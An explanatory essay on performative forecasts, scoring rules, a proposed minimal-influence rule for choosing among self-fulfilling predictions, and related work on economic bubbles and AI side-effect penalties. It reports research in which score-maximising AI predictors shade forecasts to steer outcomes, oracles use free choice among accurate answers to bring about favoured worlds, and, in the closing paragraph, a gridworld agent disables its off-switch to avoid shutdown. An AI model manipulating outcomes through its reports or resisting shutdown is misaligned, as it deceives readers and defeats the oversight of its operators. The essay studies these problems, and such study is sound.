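# Minimal-influence forecasts: choosing the accurate prediction that changes the world least

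## Why can several different forecasts all be accurate?

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability of what it predicts. Announcing rain doesn't make rain more likely, but a newspaper that announces a probable bank run may prompt depositors to withdraw their money. Such effects can make a forecast more or less likely to come true. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a clip. The platform then displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast that a road will be clear tends to turn out wrong, because drivers who hear it switch to that road and fill it.

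When publishing a forecast can affect the outcome, two or more forecasts may each come true if announced, so the forecaster cannot choose between them on accuracy alone. One proposal is to publish the accurate forecast that changes the world least. It builds on older work about whether public forecasts of social events can be accurate at all.

### Private and public predictions

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach would invalidate itself by causing economic activity that altered the outcome. He thought this problem applied to predictions about the social world generally, but not to predictions of natural events.

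*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) made the problem more precise by separating private predictions, which stay with the forecaster and have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. A prediction that is accurate while private may therefore become false when it is published. Adjusting for the public's reaction does not obviously help. *Reflexive Prediction*, the two economists' later reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, describes the regress that had originally made accurate public prediction look impossible. The forecaster publishes a figure adjusted for the expected reaction, people react to the adjusted figure and make that false too, and so on without end.

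To solve this problem, the forecaster can look for a forecast that already accounts for its own effect. Suppose the forecast is a probability p for some event. The reaction function f maps each p that the forecaster might publish to the probability f(p) that the event then has. If the forecaster is unsure about other influences on the event, f(p) averages over them. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, that is, if it is accurate once published. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of f. When publication has no effect, f is constant, and the only self-consistent forecast is the private prediction.

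### Why at least one accurate forecast exists

Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts in the same year, showed that a self-consistent forecast exists under the mild condition that f is continuous. Continuity means that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

If we plot the published forecast p on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability f(p) on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1, accurate forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve starts on or above the diagonal because a probability cannot fall below 0, and it ends on or below the diagonal because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the curve is continuous, the intermediate value theorem applied to f(p) − p shows that it must meet the diagonal at least once. With more than two possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of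 probabilities, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.

The result establishes that an accurate forecast exists but doesn't give the forecaster a way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know the whole reaction function, including how far the public will believe the announcement. Each degree of belief produces a different reaction curve and so a different accurate forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer, general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

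### When there is only one, and when there are several

The 1954 argument guarantees at least one crossing but doesn't rule out more. There is exactly one self-consistent forecast if changing the forecast always changes the outcome by a smaller amount, with the ratio of the two changes staying below some fixed number less than 1. This means the reaction function's slope stays between −1 and 1 without getting arbitrarily close to either. If the curve met the diagonal at two forecasts, the outcome would differ between them by exactly as much as the forecast, which the condition forbids. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a continuous curve that slopes downward crosses the diagonal only once, however steep it is.

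Whether several forecasts can all be accurate therefore depends a good deal on how readers respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing between two routes are hermits, so a forecast that most cars will take one road pushes cars onto the other. Depositors are trackers, because each wants to withdraw if the others are about to. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton used the bank run as the classic case of a self-fulfilling expectation. In Palacio-Vera's model, if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, whatever the forecaster announces comes true. The reaction function lies along the diagonal, and the accurate forecasts form a continuum.

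Most cases of interest fall between a single crossing and a continuum. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a small example that is convenient to work with. A newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run after publication is

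f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product on the right is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so those are the self-consistent forecasts. The newspaper could accurately announce either a 10% or a 90% chance of a run on the same bank on the same day, because the chance would then equal whichever of the two it announced.

The slope of f explains why there are three crossings. For forecasts between 0.30 and about 0.77, the slope is above 1, so raising the newspaper's forecast by one percentage point raises the chance of a run by more than one point. Outside that range, it raises the chance by less than one point. The curve therefore falls below the diagonal after 0.1, crosses back above it at 0.6, and drops below it again after 0.9.

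### Why 0.6 is unstable

The slopes at the three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64 respectively. Suppose the newspaper publishes a figure, observes the resulting chance, publishes that next, and repeats, as in the old regress of adjusted forecasts. Close to a self-consistent forecast, each round multiplies the gap between the published figure and that forecast by roughly the slope. The gap therefore shrinks to about 40% of its size each round near 0.1 and to about 64% near 0.9, but grows by about 22.5% near 0.6.

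A newspaper that starts at 0.50 then publishes 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and ends up at 0.1. One that starts at 0.70 then publishes 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and ends up at 0.9. The regress ends in both cases, but where it ends depends on whether it started above or below 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues state more generally that repeated updating converges from any starting point if the slope condition for uniqueness holds everywhere, and from nearby starting points if the condition holds at the self-consistent forecast itself.

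The instability of 0.6 comes from this process of adjustment and does not make 0.6 less accurate. A forecaster who knew f and published exactly 0.6 would be right. Publishing 0.62 would be nearly accurate, since the true chance would then be about 0.624. But a forecaster who corrected that small error would move further from 0.6.

### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

One way to try to choose among the three forecasts is to compare their scores. The usual measures are proper scoring rules, which score a forecaster based on the stated probabilities and the actual outcome. Under a proper rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting honestly, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. A standard example is the quadratic score, which equals twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities.

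An accurate forecast p of an event with two possible outcomes has an expected quadratic score of p² + (1 − p)². The three candidate forecasts for the bank compare as follows.

| Published forecast | Slope of f | Repeated updating nearby | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | converges to it | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | moves away from it | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | converges to it | 0.82 |

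All three forecasts are equally accurate, but 0.6 scores much lower. With that forecast, the outcome is close to a coin toss, and even a perfectly informed forecaster scores badly on coin tosses. A forecaster who wants a high score and can choose which world comes about will prefer a predictable one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as a difference between learning and steering. A forecaster can do well by learning the world as it is, or by steering it towards a state that is easier to predict.

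The quadratic score leaves 0.1 and 0.9 tied, although the two outcomes are very different for depositors. Changing the scoring rule can break the tie, but for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If the newspaper's owner adds a bonus of a tenth of a point whenever a run occurs, the rule is still proper, because the bonus does not depend on the forecast. But the expected score is now 0.91 at 0.9 and 0.83 at 0.1, so the forecaster has a reason to bring about the run. Awarding the bonus when no run occurs reverses the ranking. With ordinary forecasts, such a bonus would not matter, because the forecaster cannot affect whether it is awarded.

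Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest report maximizes the expected score) avoids preferences of this sort. The expected score of an accurate forecast is a strictly convex function of the forecast, so its graph curves upward. An accurate forecast that lies between others can therefore never score highest. With two outcomes, the highest-scoring accurate forecast is always the lowest or the highest available.

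### Score-maximising forecasts are usually inaccurate

A forecaster who maximises the expected score has no reason to choose only among accurate forecasts, as assumed so far. On the bank-run curve, the best report under the quadratic score is p = 1, which says the run is certain. That report makes the true chance of a run 0.946 and earns an expected score of 0.892, against 0.82 for either of the best accurate reports. The forecaster loses a little score because the report is slightly inaccurate, but gains more because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

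The calculus is short for two outcomes. As p changes, the expected quadratic score changes at the rate

4(f(p) − p) + 2f′(p)(2p − 1),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The left-hand term is the pull towards accuracy, and it vanishes at a self-consistent forecast. The right-hand term is the reward for moving the world, and it generally does not vanish there. At 0.9 it equals 2 × 0.64 × 0.8, or about 1.02, so shading the forecast upward pays. It is zero only if the forecast has no effect at the margin or if p happens to be exactly one half.

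Oesterheld and colleagues show that the highest-scoring forecast is normally not self-consistent. If a smooth reaction function is drawn at random, then under fairly mild assumptions, with probability one no self-consistent forecast maximises the score, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The problem can remain even when there is only one self-consistent forecast. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a reaction function whose only self-consistent forecast scores lower than some other report.

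The errors can be larger when the forecast influences events more strongly. Under the quadratic score with two outcomes, the stated probability can differ from the true one by at most half the maximum slope of f. For example, if changing the forecast by one percentage point shifts the true probability by 0.2 points, the forecast could be wrong by up to ten percentage points. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, the largest errors reached this bound for slopes up to 0.5.

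For two outcomes, a specially designed rule can make the error as small as one likes, but the stakes then vary enormously across ranges of probabilities. An AI system trained on such a rule might predict well near a probability of two thirds and poorly near one half. No proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes. Even the specially designed rules favour an extreme self-consistent forecast over the others.

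Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes to estimate typical errors. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions, computed the score-maximising forecast for each, and dropped 52 runs that did not finish within two minutes. In the remaining 948, the mean straight-line distance between the stated and true probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The middle half of the runs fell between 0.042 and 0.138. Linear functions of this kind have exactly one self-consistent forecast except in degenerate cases, so these errors do not come from having several to choose from. Because the simulated audiences were randomly generated, it is hard to say how the errors compare with those real readers would produce.

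### Finding an accurate forecast in practice

If maximising a score does not lead to accurate forecasts, a forecaster needs another method, preferably one that does not require knowing f in advance. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides one. The forecaster publishes predictions over many rounds, observes the outcome after each, and updates with an existing algorithm for online calibration, which keeps the running errors small even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. The final forecaster uses a prediction rule picked at random from those rounds. Its predictions match outcomes on average, both overall and within every group of cases that a chosen collection of tests can pick out. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, about as fast as in ordinary statistics, where predictions do not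 affect outcomes.

This largely answers Palacio-Vera's complaint about how much a forecaster must know. But it depends on many rounds in which people react the same way, and a newspaper covering one troubled bank will not get those.

The method also works when reactions to the forecast are discontinuous, which matters because many real reactions involve thresholds. School counsellors, for instance, may give extra attention to every student whose predicted chance is below a fixed cutoff. In Perdomo's example, a forecast of p makes the true probability p + 0.01 if p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is self-consistent, because the true probability jumps from above the forecast to below it. But a forecaster who chooses at random, with equal odds, between one half and a number just above it is right on average, and passes every test that varies continuously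 with the forecast.

Perdomo uses the same example to show that a forecaster can be accurate in this sense and still predict badly. The randomising forecaster has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible on that problem, while always announcing 0, or always announcing 1, would give an error of 0.01. The tests also don't narrow down the choice in the bank-run case. A newspaper would pass all of them if it published 0.9 every time, or if it published 0.1 half the time and 0.9 the other half.

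## What is a minimal-influence forecast?

A minimal-influence forecast is the self-consistent forecast whose publication changes the world least. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The newspaper would publish whichever leaves the chance of a run closest to what it would have been without a forecast.

No single paper appears to state this rule in full. Parts of it come from Stuart Armstrong's designs for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions, and from research on penalising AI systems for side effects. Two papers supply much of the rest. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) explains that a capable oracle allowed to choose among self-consistent answers could use that freedom to bring about outcomes it happens to favour, such as a world that is easier to predict. *Safety from Honesty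 in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the expected harm of releasing a prediction with that of withholding it.

If the danger comes from letting the forecaster choose among accurate predictions, a good rule should leave it no choice. The definition therefore has to cover ties, rounding and the form of the answer as well as the ordinary case.

### The definition

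Suppose someone has already fixed the set of forecasts that the newspaper may publish, such as all single probabilities between 0 and 1. The watched variables are the features of the world whose disturbance counts. Let W(p) be their probability distribution if the newspaper publishes p, and W(none) their distribution if it publishes no forecast. A distance measure d gives a number for how far apart two distributions are. The minimal-influence forecast is the p that

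minimises d(W(p), W(none)) among all p with f(p) = p.

To apply this, the newspaper first discards every forecast that would be inaccurate once published, then compares the influence of those that remain. The absence of a forecast is only one possible baseline, and many distance measures could serve as d.

In the simplest version, the newspaper considers only whether the bank suffers a run, and measures distance as the absolute difference between two probabilities. The baseline is a single number b, the chance of a run without a forecast, and the influence of publishing p is |f(p) − b|. A self-consistent forecast has f(p) = p, so its influence is |p − b|, and the newspaper publishes the self-consistent forecast closest to b.

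A minimal-influence forecaster usually can't publish the baseline. If the chance of a run would be 20% without a forecast, announcing 20% lowers it to 15.8%, which makes the announcement wrong. The baseline is an accurate forecast only when it is self-consistent, meaning that announcing it leaves the probability unchanged. Its influence is then zero, so the rule selects it.

The rule doesn't limit how much influence a forecast can have. If there is only one self-consistent forecast, the newspaper publishes it even if publishing it raises the chance of a run from 5% to 95%. The rule also assumes that the newspaper will publish something. Silence has zero influence by definition, so if it counted as an answer, no forecast could have less influence.

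In Bengio and colleagues' design, a trained predictor estimates probabilities and separate code decides what to release. The code withholds a prediction if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set threshold, compared with withholding it. A newspaper could add a similar check to the minimal-influence rule, and the check would sometimes block the forecast that the rule selects.

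### The bank run

With a baseline of 0.2, the three self-consistent forecasts have influences of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so the newspaper publishes 10%. With a baseline of 0.4, the influences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so it publishes 60%.

The second result is odd because the bank would probably have escaped a run without a forecast, but the announcement makes a run more likely than not. Readers' reactions would also lead to a lower forecast if the newspaper announced 40% and kept revising its figure to match the resulting chance of a run. It would publish 35.5%, then 30.4%, 25.0% and 19.9%, and end up near 10%.

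| Baseline | Influence of 0.1 | Influence of 0.6 | Influence of 0.9 | Minimal-influence forecast | Where repeated revision from the baseline leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

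The two right-hand columns disagree for baselines between 0.35 and 0.75, except at 0.6, because the distance measure depends only on where the outcome ends up, not on which way readers would push it. The same disagreement can occur on any continuous reaction curve with two stable self-consistent forecasts. An unstable forecast lies somewhere between them, and a baseline between the two stable forecasts can easily be closest to the unstable one.

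The selected forecast jumps from 10% to 60% at a baseline of 35%, halfway between the two, and jumps again at 75%. Nobody observes the baseline once the newspaper has published, so the newspaper has to estimate it. Two analysts who estimate it at 34% and 36% nearly agree, but they would select forecasts 50 points apart. Heitzig makes a related objection to reporting an interval that ends at the nearest stable forecast, because the midpoint where the answer jumps has no significance for how readers behave.

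If the baseline is exactly 0.35, the forecasts of 10% and 60% both have an influence of 0.25, so the definition doesn't determine which to choose. Exact ties will be rare, but a newspaper that knows only that the baseline is between 0.3 and 0.4 also can't tell which forecast has less influence.

A second criterion, written down in advance, would settle such cases. According to Heitzig, one criterion Bengio and colleagues offer for choosing among self-consistent predictions is a lower predicted probability of harm. If a run counts as the harm, the newspaper would break the tie in favour of 10%. Used on its own, this criterion would select 10% at every baseline. The check on excess harm would also block a forecast that raises the chance of a run from 40% to 60% if the threshold were below about 0.81 in log-odds, since that change multiplies the odds by 2.25.

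A developer could not obtain the minimal-influence rule just by choosing a strictly proper scoring rule, because no such scoring rule ranks the middle forecast, 60%, highest.

### Why accuracy comes first

An alternative is to put both aims into one formula and let the newspaper trade them off. It could minimise

(f(p) − p)² + λ(f(p) − b)²,

where the first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises influence, and λ sets the weight on influence. With a baseline of 0.4 and λ = 1, publishing 60% incurs a penalty of 0.04 and publishing 10% incurs 0.09. Publishing 43.8% incurs only about 0.0014. The chance of a run would then be 40.0%, exactly as if the newspaper had stayed silent, but the forecast would be wrong by 3.8 points.

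A smaller weight λ reduces the error but doesn't remove it. At a self-consistent forecast, a tiny change in p barely changes the first term, but it changes the second at the rate 2λf′(p)(p − b). That rate is zero only if the forecast already equals the baseline or if a tiny change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome. As λ shrinks towards zero, the best forecast under the formula approaches the minimal-influence forecast, provided f is continuous and there is no tie.

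A forecaster could reasonably trade some accuracy for less influence. By insisting on accuracy, the newspaper moves the chance of a run by 20 points to avoid an error of 3.8 points, and a depositor might well prefer the error. Against this, Oesterheld and colleagues argue that readers can base decisions on a forecast only if they know it is close to the truth. Readers who learned that the newspaper shaded its figures would also start correcting for the shading, which would change the reaction function the newspaper had relied on.

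Adding a penalty to a proper scoring rule (regularising it) also makes the rule improper, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, so honest reporting may not be best even when forecasts have no effect. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% whatever the newspaper publishes, but its owner wrongly believes the baseline is 20%. If the owner pays the forecaster the quadratic score minus the squared distance between the forecast and that baseline, the forecaster maximises their expected payment by reporting 26.7%.

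*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a penalty of this type. An expert receives a score minus the expected penalty from an audit, which grows with the gap between the published forecast and the probability the event would have had without it. In Chan's "drift" model, publishing a forecast pulls the true probability part of the way towards it. Suppose the pull is halfway and the unpublished probability is 70%. Publishing 70% would be accurate and have no influence. But if the score is quadratic and the expected penalty equals the squared gap, the expert does best by publishing 80%, which makes the true probability 75%. A penalty ten times as large lowers the expert's best forecast to 71%. No finite penalty lowers it to exactly 70%, because the score still rewards making the outcome more predictable.

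Chan proposes paying the expert a constant amount, so that only the audit cost depends on the forecast. The expert then publishes the probability the event would have if no forecast were published. This works under drift but generally not in the "reversion" model, where confident forecasts make the outcome less certain, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. If a candidate would have a 90% chance without a forecast, publishing 90% lowers that chance to 64.4%. The only self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still accurate after it is published, is 77.7%.

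Publishing 90%, the forecast that matches the baseline, moves the candidate's chance by 25.6 points. Publishing 77.7% is more accurate and moves it by only 12.3 points. A penalty on influence therefore has to measure how far the resulting world is from the baseline. This equals the distance between the forecast and the baseline only when the forecast is self-consistent. Chan counts any report other than the unpublished probability as manipulation, but acknowledges that this is less clear when every possible report would change the outcome.

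### When no accurate forecast exists

If the reaction function jumps over the diagonal, as in Perdomo's example, the first step may leave no forecasts to compare. The newspaper then needs a fallback.

Continuity guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but without an assumption of that kind, very little does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers a forecaster who knows only which factors can cause which. A correct forecast is then guaranteed to exist only if the target does not depend on the forecast, in which case there is just one correct answer. A newspaper might get such a target by asking a conditional question, such as how likely the bank is to fail if a fifth of its depositors withdraw. If the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals, the answer is the same whatever the newspaper prints, so no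 minimal-influence rule is needed to choose between correct forecasts.

The newspaper could otherwise stay silent, or accept forecasts that are nearly accurate. It needs some tolerance for error anyway if it rounds its figures. With a tolerance of half a percentage point, the acceptable whole-number forecasts in the bank-run example are 10%, 58% to 62%, and 89% to 91%. With a baseline of 40%, the newspaper would publish 58%, and the true chance would be about 57.5%.

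A large tolerance defeats the purpose of putting accuracy first. At 5.4 points, every forecast from 10% to 100% passes, including 43.8%, which leaves the chance of a run unchanged. In Perdomo's example, every forecast is wrong by one point, so all of them pass at a tolerance of one point. Setting the tolerance therefore means deciding how much accuracy the newspaper may give up for less influence, as choosing λ does.

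### Why the answer format must be fixed

If the newspaper may publish a range, it can say that the chance of a run is between 0% and 100%. This forecast is certain to be right but gives readers no information, so they will probably behave much as they would have without it. The minimal-influence rule therefore gives forecasters who can choose how precise to be a reason to make forecasts too vague to be useful.

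Heitzig gives an example in which a startup founder asks an oracle how likely the company is to succeed. Without an answer, the chance of success is 40%. Single forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once announced. If the oracle gives a range, the founder reacts to its midpoint, but the ambiguity moves the chance back towards 40%. Announcing a range of 10% to 90% makes the chance about 41%. This range is accurate in the weak sense that it contains the resulting probability, and its influence is about one percentage point. The least influential of the three single forecasts, 10%, has an influence of 30 percentage points.

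Banning completely empty answers does not solve the problem. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which covers methods that predict a set of possible outcomes instead of one, calls a set nontrivial if it leaves out at least one outcome at least some of the time. This is close to the weakest requirement one could impose. In the founder's case, much narrower ranges would meet an analogous requirement and still have almost no influence. Under Heitzig's formulas, announcing "between 38% and 59%" leaves the chance of success at 39.9%. The forecast looks informative and the resulting probability falls inside it, but its influence is only a tenth of a point.

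The range also fails, because a founder who reads it, settles on 40% and acts on that figure lowers the chance to about 31%, which is outside the range. Heitzig proposes a stricter test that this range would fail. Under this test, a range must contain every probability that could result from a reader narrowing it down and acting on the narrower answer, and no others. The full range from 0% to 100% passes only if readers' reactions could produce every probability in it.

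When a rule selects a single forecast, it is simpler to fix the format before the forecaster sees the question, for instance as one probability in whole percentage points. The question must also be fixed, because otherwise a newspaper could reduce its influence by replacing "a run on this bank by Friday" with the vaguer "trouble at some bank this year", even while publishing a precise number.

### Is it a "fundamental" forecast?

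The proposal also calls the minimal-influence forecast the fundamental forecast, but economists already use "fundamental" in a different sense. An asset's fundamental price reflects things like its dividends and the interest rate, and a bubble is an extra component on top of that price. Also in economics, a sunspot is a signal that affects the economy only because people expect it to.

Economists face a problem similar to the newspaper's. In rational-expectations models, people's forecasts are right on average given what they know, and several paths for the economy often satisfy this condition. McCallum (1999), in *Roles of the Minimal State Variable Criterion in Rational Expectations Models*, defends the minimal-state-variable criterion for choosing one. For linear models, the criterion allows only linear solutions that depend on a minimal set of variables. A set is minimal if removing any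 variable would leave no solution valid for all allowed parameter values. If several solutions remain, the criterion selects the one that still uses a minimal set in every special case of the model, including cases where some parameters are zero.

McCallum illustrates this with a model of inflation in which the central bank adjusts money growth in response to last period's inflation. Suppose it raises money growth by half a point for each point of inflation. With one of the parameter settings he uses, the model has two solutions. An extra point of inflation adds 0.11 points to the next period's inflation in the first solution and 1.14 points in the second, where inflation grows without limit. If the central bank instead ignores past inflation, these effects become zero and 1.25 points. Past inflation then no longer appears in the model's equations, so in the second solution it affects the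 present only because people expect it to. McCallum therefore selects the first solution, including when the central bank does respond to inflation.

A share price shows how far this is from minimal influence. Suppose a share pays 5 a year and the interest rate is 5%. Buyers will pay today's value of the dividend plus next year's expected price, which is (5 + expected price)/1.05. A constant price of 100 fits this formula, because 105/1.05 = 100. But the share can also trade at 120 today if everyone expects 121 next year, because 126/1.05 = 120. The extra 20 is a bubble, which must grow by 5% a year for buyers to keep paying it.

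Suppose the share is trading at 120, and a forecaster whom all traders believe is about to announce next year's price. Without an announcement, that price would be 121. A forecast of 121 would come true and change nothing, because traders already expect it. A forecast of 100, the fundamental price, would also come true, because the price would fall to 100 at once and stay there. McCallum's criterion gives 100. The minimal-influence forecast is 121, which has an influence of zero, compared with 21 for a forecast of 100.

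The minimal-influence rule preserves whatever expectations people already hold. It stops the forecaster from starting a bubble when the share is trading at 100, but also from ending a bubble that is already under way. Similarly, if a rumour has already raised the chance of a bank run to 85%, the nearest self-consistent forecast is 90%, and the newspaper's forecast confirms the panic. This fits the aim of changing little, but it makes "fundamental" a misleading name.

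The two rules would agree more often if bubbles were rare. The share example assumes that nothing forces the bubble to end, and McCallum accepts that economic theory gives no general reason to rule bubbles out, but he thinks it plausible that actual markets are generally free of them. If he is right, the price without a forecast would usually be the fundamental price, and publishing that price as the forecast would usually have no influence.

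McCallum's objections to another criterion apply more directly to the minimal-influence rule. In 1977 the economist John Taylor proposed choosing the solution in which a variable such as inflation fluctuates least. McCallum replies that most models contain several variables of interest, and that the solution with the least fluctuation may differ from one variable to another. The minimal-influence rule has the same problem if the newspaper considers more than one outcome, since the forecast that least disturbs withdrawals may not be the one that least disturbs the bank's share price. McCallum also objects that nobody in the economy has an incentive to bring about the path with the least fluctuation, so there is no reason to expect it in practice. That objection is weaker here, because the newspaper chooses which forecast to publish.

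### Disputes over McCallum's criterion

Economists also disagree about whether McCallum's criterion picks out the fundamental solution. Kenneth Froot and Maurice Obstfeld argued in 1991 that it does not give a unique answer, because a nonlinear function of the same minimal variable can also solve a model. McCallum answers that the criterion allows only linear solutions, a restriction he says he would have stated in 1983 had he realised it was needed. He claims that the selected solution is unique by construction, and separately offers a conjecture, which others could refute, that it is bubble-free.

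In *Nonuniqueness in Rational Expectations Models*, Backus doubts that McCallum's criterion adds much to the usual practice of keeping only solutions that do not explode. He argues that the two approaches have a very similar structure, and that McCallum's also fails when the usual stability conditions do not give a unique bounded solution. McCallum's 1999 paper, however, describes cases with infinitely many stable solutions and maintains that the criterion still selects one.

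Desgranges and Gauthier (2003), in *Uniqueness of Bubble-Free Solution in Linear Rational Expectations Models*, question the reasoning behind that separation. They accept that a solution with unnecessary lagged variables contains a bubble. But several solutions may have the minimum number of lags. McCallum chooses among them by requiring that a solution stay minimal even when some parameters are zero, and this requirement seems unrelated to what a bubble is. In their basic model there are two such solutions, each with its own constant growth rate, and they see no prior reason to call either one bubble-free.

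Desgranges and Gauthier propose a test based on sunspots. People observe a random public signal with two possible values and believe that the economy's growth rate depends on it. The test is whether such beliefs can be self-fulfilling when both growth rates lie very close to the rate in one of the original solutions. Desgranges and Gauthier prove that this cannot happen near the solution whose growth rate is smaller in absolute value, but can happen arbitrarily close to the other. For it to happen near a given solution, the signal's persistence, a number between −1 and 1, would have to equal the other solution's growth rate divided by the given solution's rate. Near the solution with the smaller rate, that ratio is always greater than 1 in absolute value.

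Their test selects the same solution as McCallum's criterion, and they extend the result to models with any number of lags. This gives his conclusion a better argument than the one they criticised. Under either argument, a solution counts as fundamental because of how the economy works, regardless of what people currently expect. By contrast, the minimal-influence forecast for the share would change from 100 to 121 if traders' expectations changed, even if the dividend and interest rate stayed the same.

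## What does the definition take from side-effect penalties?

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change an AI system makes to the world that its designer did not ask for. A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way because nobody told it to avoid the vase. A side-effect penalty lowers the system's score for changing the world, whether or not anyone listed the change as harmful. The minimal-influence rule takes from this research the idea of choosing a baseline and measuring the world's distance from it.

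### The original penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed giving an AI system the objective

U = u − μR.

Here u scores performance on the assigned task, R measures how much the system changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. The proposal was meant for very powerful systems, which might filter spam by shutting down the internet if they maximized only u. Designers would struggle to list every disaster of this kind in advance, so R covers all important changes, good or bad.

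The baseline is a world in which the system was never turned on. To give that world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty, R, compares the likely future if the signal gets through with the likely future if it does not. They suggest several ways to make this comparison, such as tracking millions of varied quantities, from the air pressure in Dhaka to closing prices in Shanghai, or asking how hard it would be to detect later that the system had run. They also cap the task score, u, but not R, so a huge gain on the task can never justify a huge change to the world.

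The weight μ is hard to set. A developer could start with a μ so large that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. But a single reduction might take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, and there may not even be a safe setting in between. If the system does anything noticeable, people may report on it, and the news alone could affect economic policy or later AI development.

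The simplest remedy Armstrong and Levinstein offer is to exempt the system's message from the penalty. A backup device sends a random message if the system is off, and R compares only worlds in which the same message went out. The penalty then covers only effects the system has by means other than the message. They point out that this does not make the message itself safe.

For a system that only publishes forecasts, the exemption leaves nothing to penalise. An announcement of "a 90% chance of a run" has the same effect on depositors whether an AI system or a random device produced it, provided they trust it equally in both cases. The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would therefore all have a penalty of zero. The minimal-influence rule penalises what Armstrong and Levinstein exempted.

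### Measuring what remains possible

Later researchers tested penalties on reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Most of the tests used gridworlds, small simulated grids in which the agent moves one square at a time. The new penalties depended on what the agent could still do after an action, as well as on what the action had changed.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as the agent's best chance of getting from x to y, optionally discounted for the time it takes. Their relative reachability penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

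d(s, s′) = the average, over all states y, of max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

Each state that has become harder to reach increases the penalty, and those that have become easier to reach don't affect it. The agent receives its task reward minus β times the penalty. Ideally, β is large enough that an agent crossing a room walks around a vase, but small enough that an agent told to make an omelette still breaks eggs.

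In one gridworld, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. An agent with no penalty took the short route. An agent penalized for making the baseline state unreachable also took it, because neither route allows an exact return to the baseline, so both get the maximum penalty. Relative reachability penalizes the short route more, because a box in the corner rules out many more future states, and agents with this penalty almost always took the longer route.

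These results depend on a well-chosen penalty weight, β. For each penalty and gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on the designer's true goal, which the agent never saw. A designer who could write down that goal would need a penalty much less.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, look at goals instead of states. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under the i-th function if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The agent receives

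r(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, none)| / Σ Q_i(s, none),

where r is the task reward, "none" means doing nothing, and λ is the weight. The idea is that an action which greatly changes the agent's ability to pursue many random goals probably also affects the goal the designer really had in mind.

This penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. One of the five gridworlds that Turner and colleagues used shows why. In it, the simulation shuts the agent down before it reaches its goal unless the agent disables an off-switch. An agent that has been shut down can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

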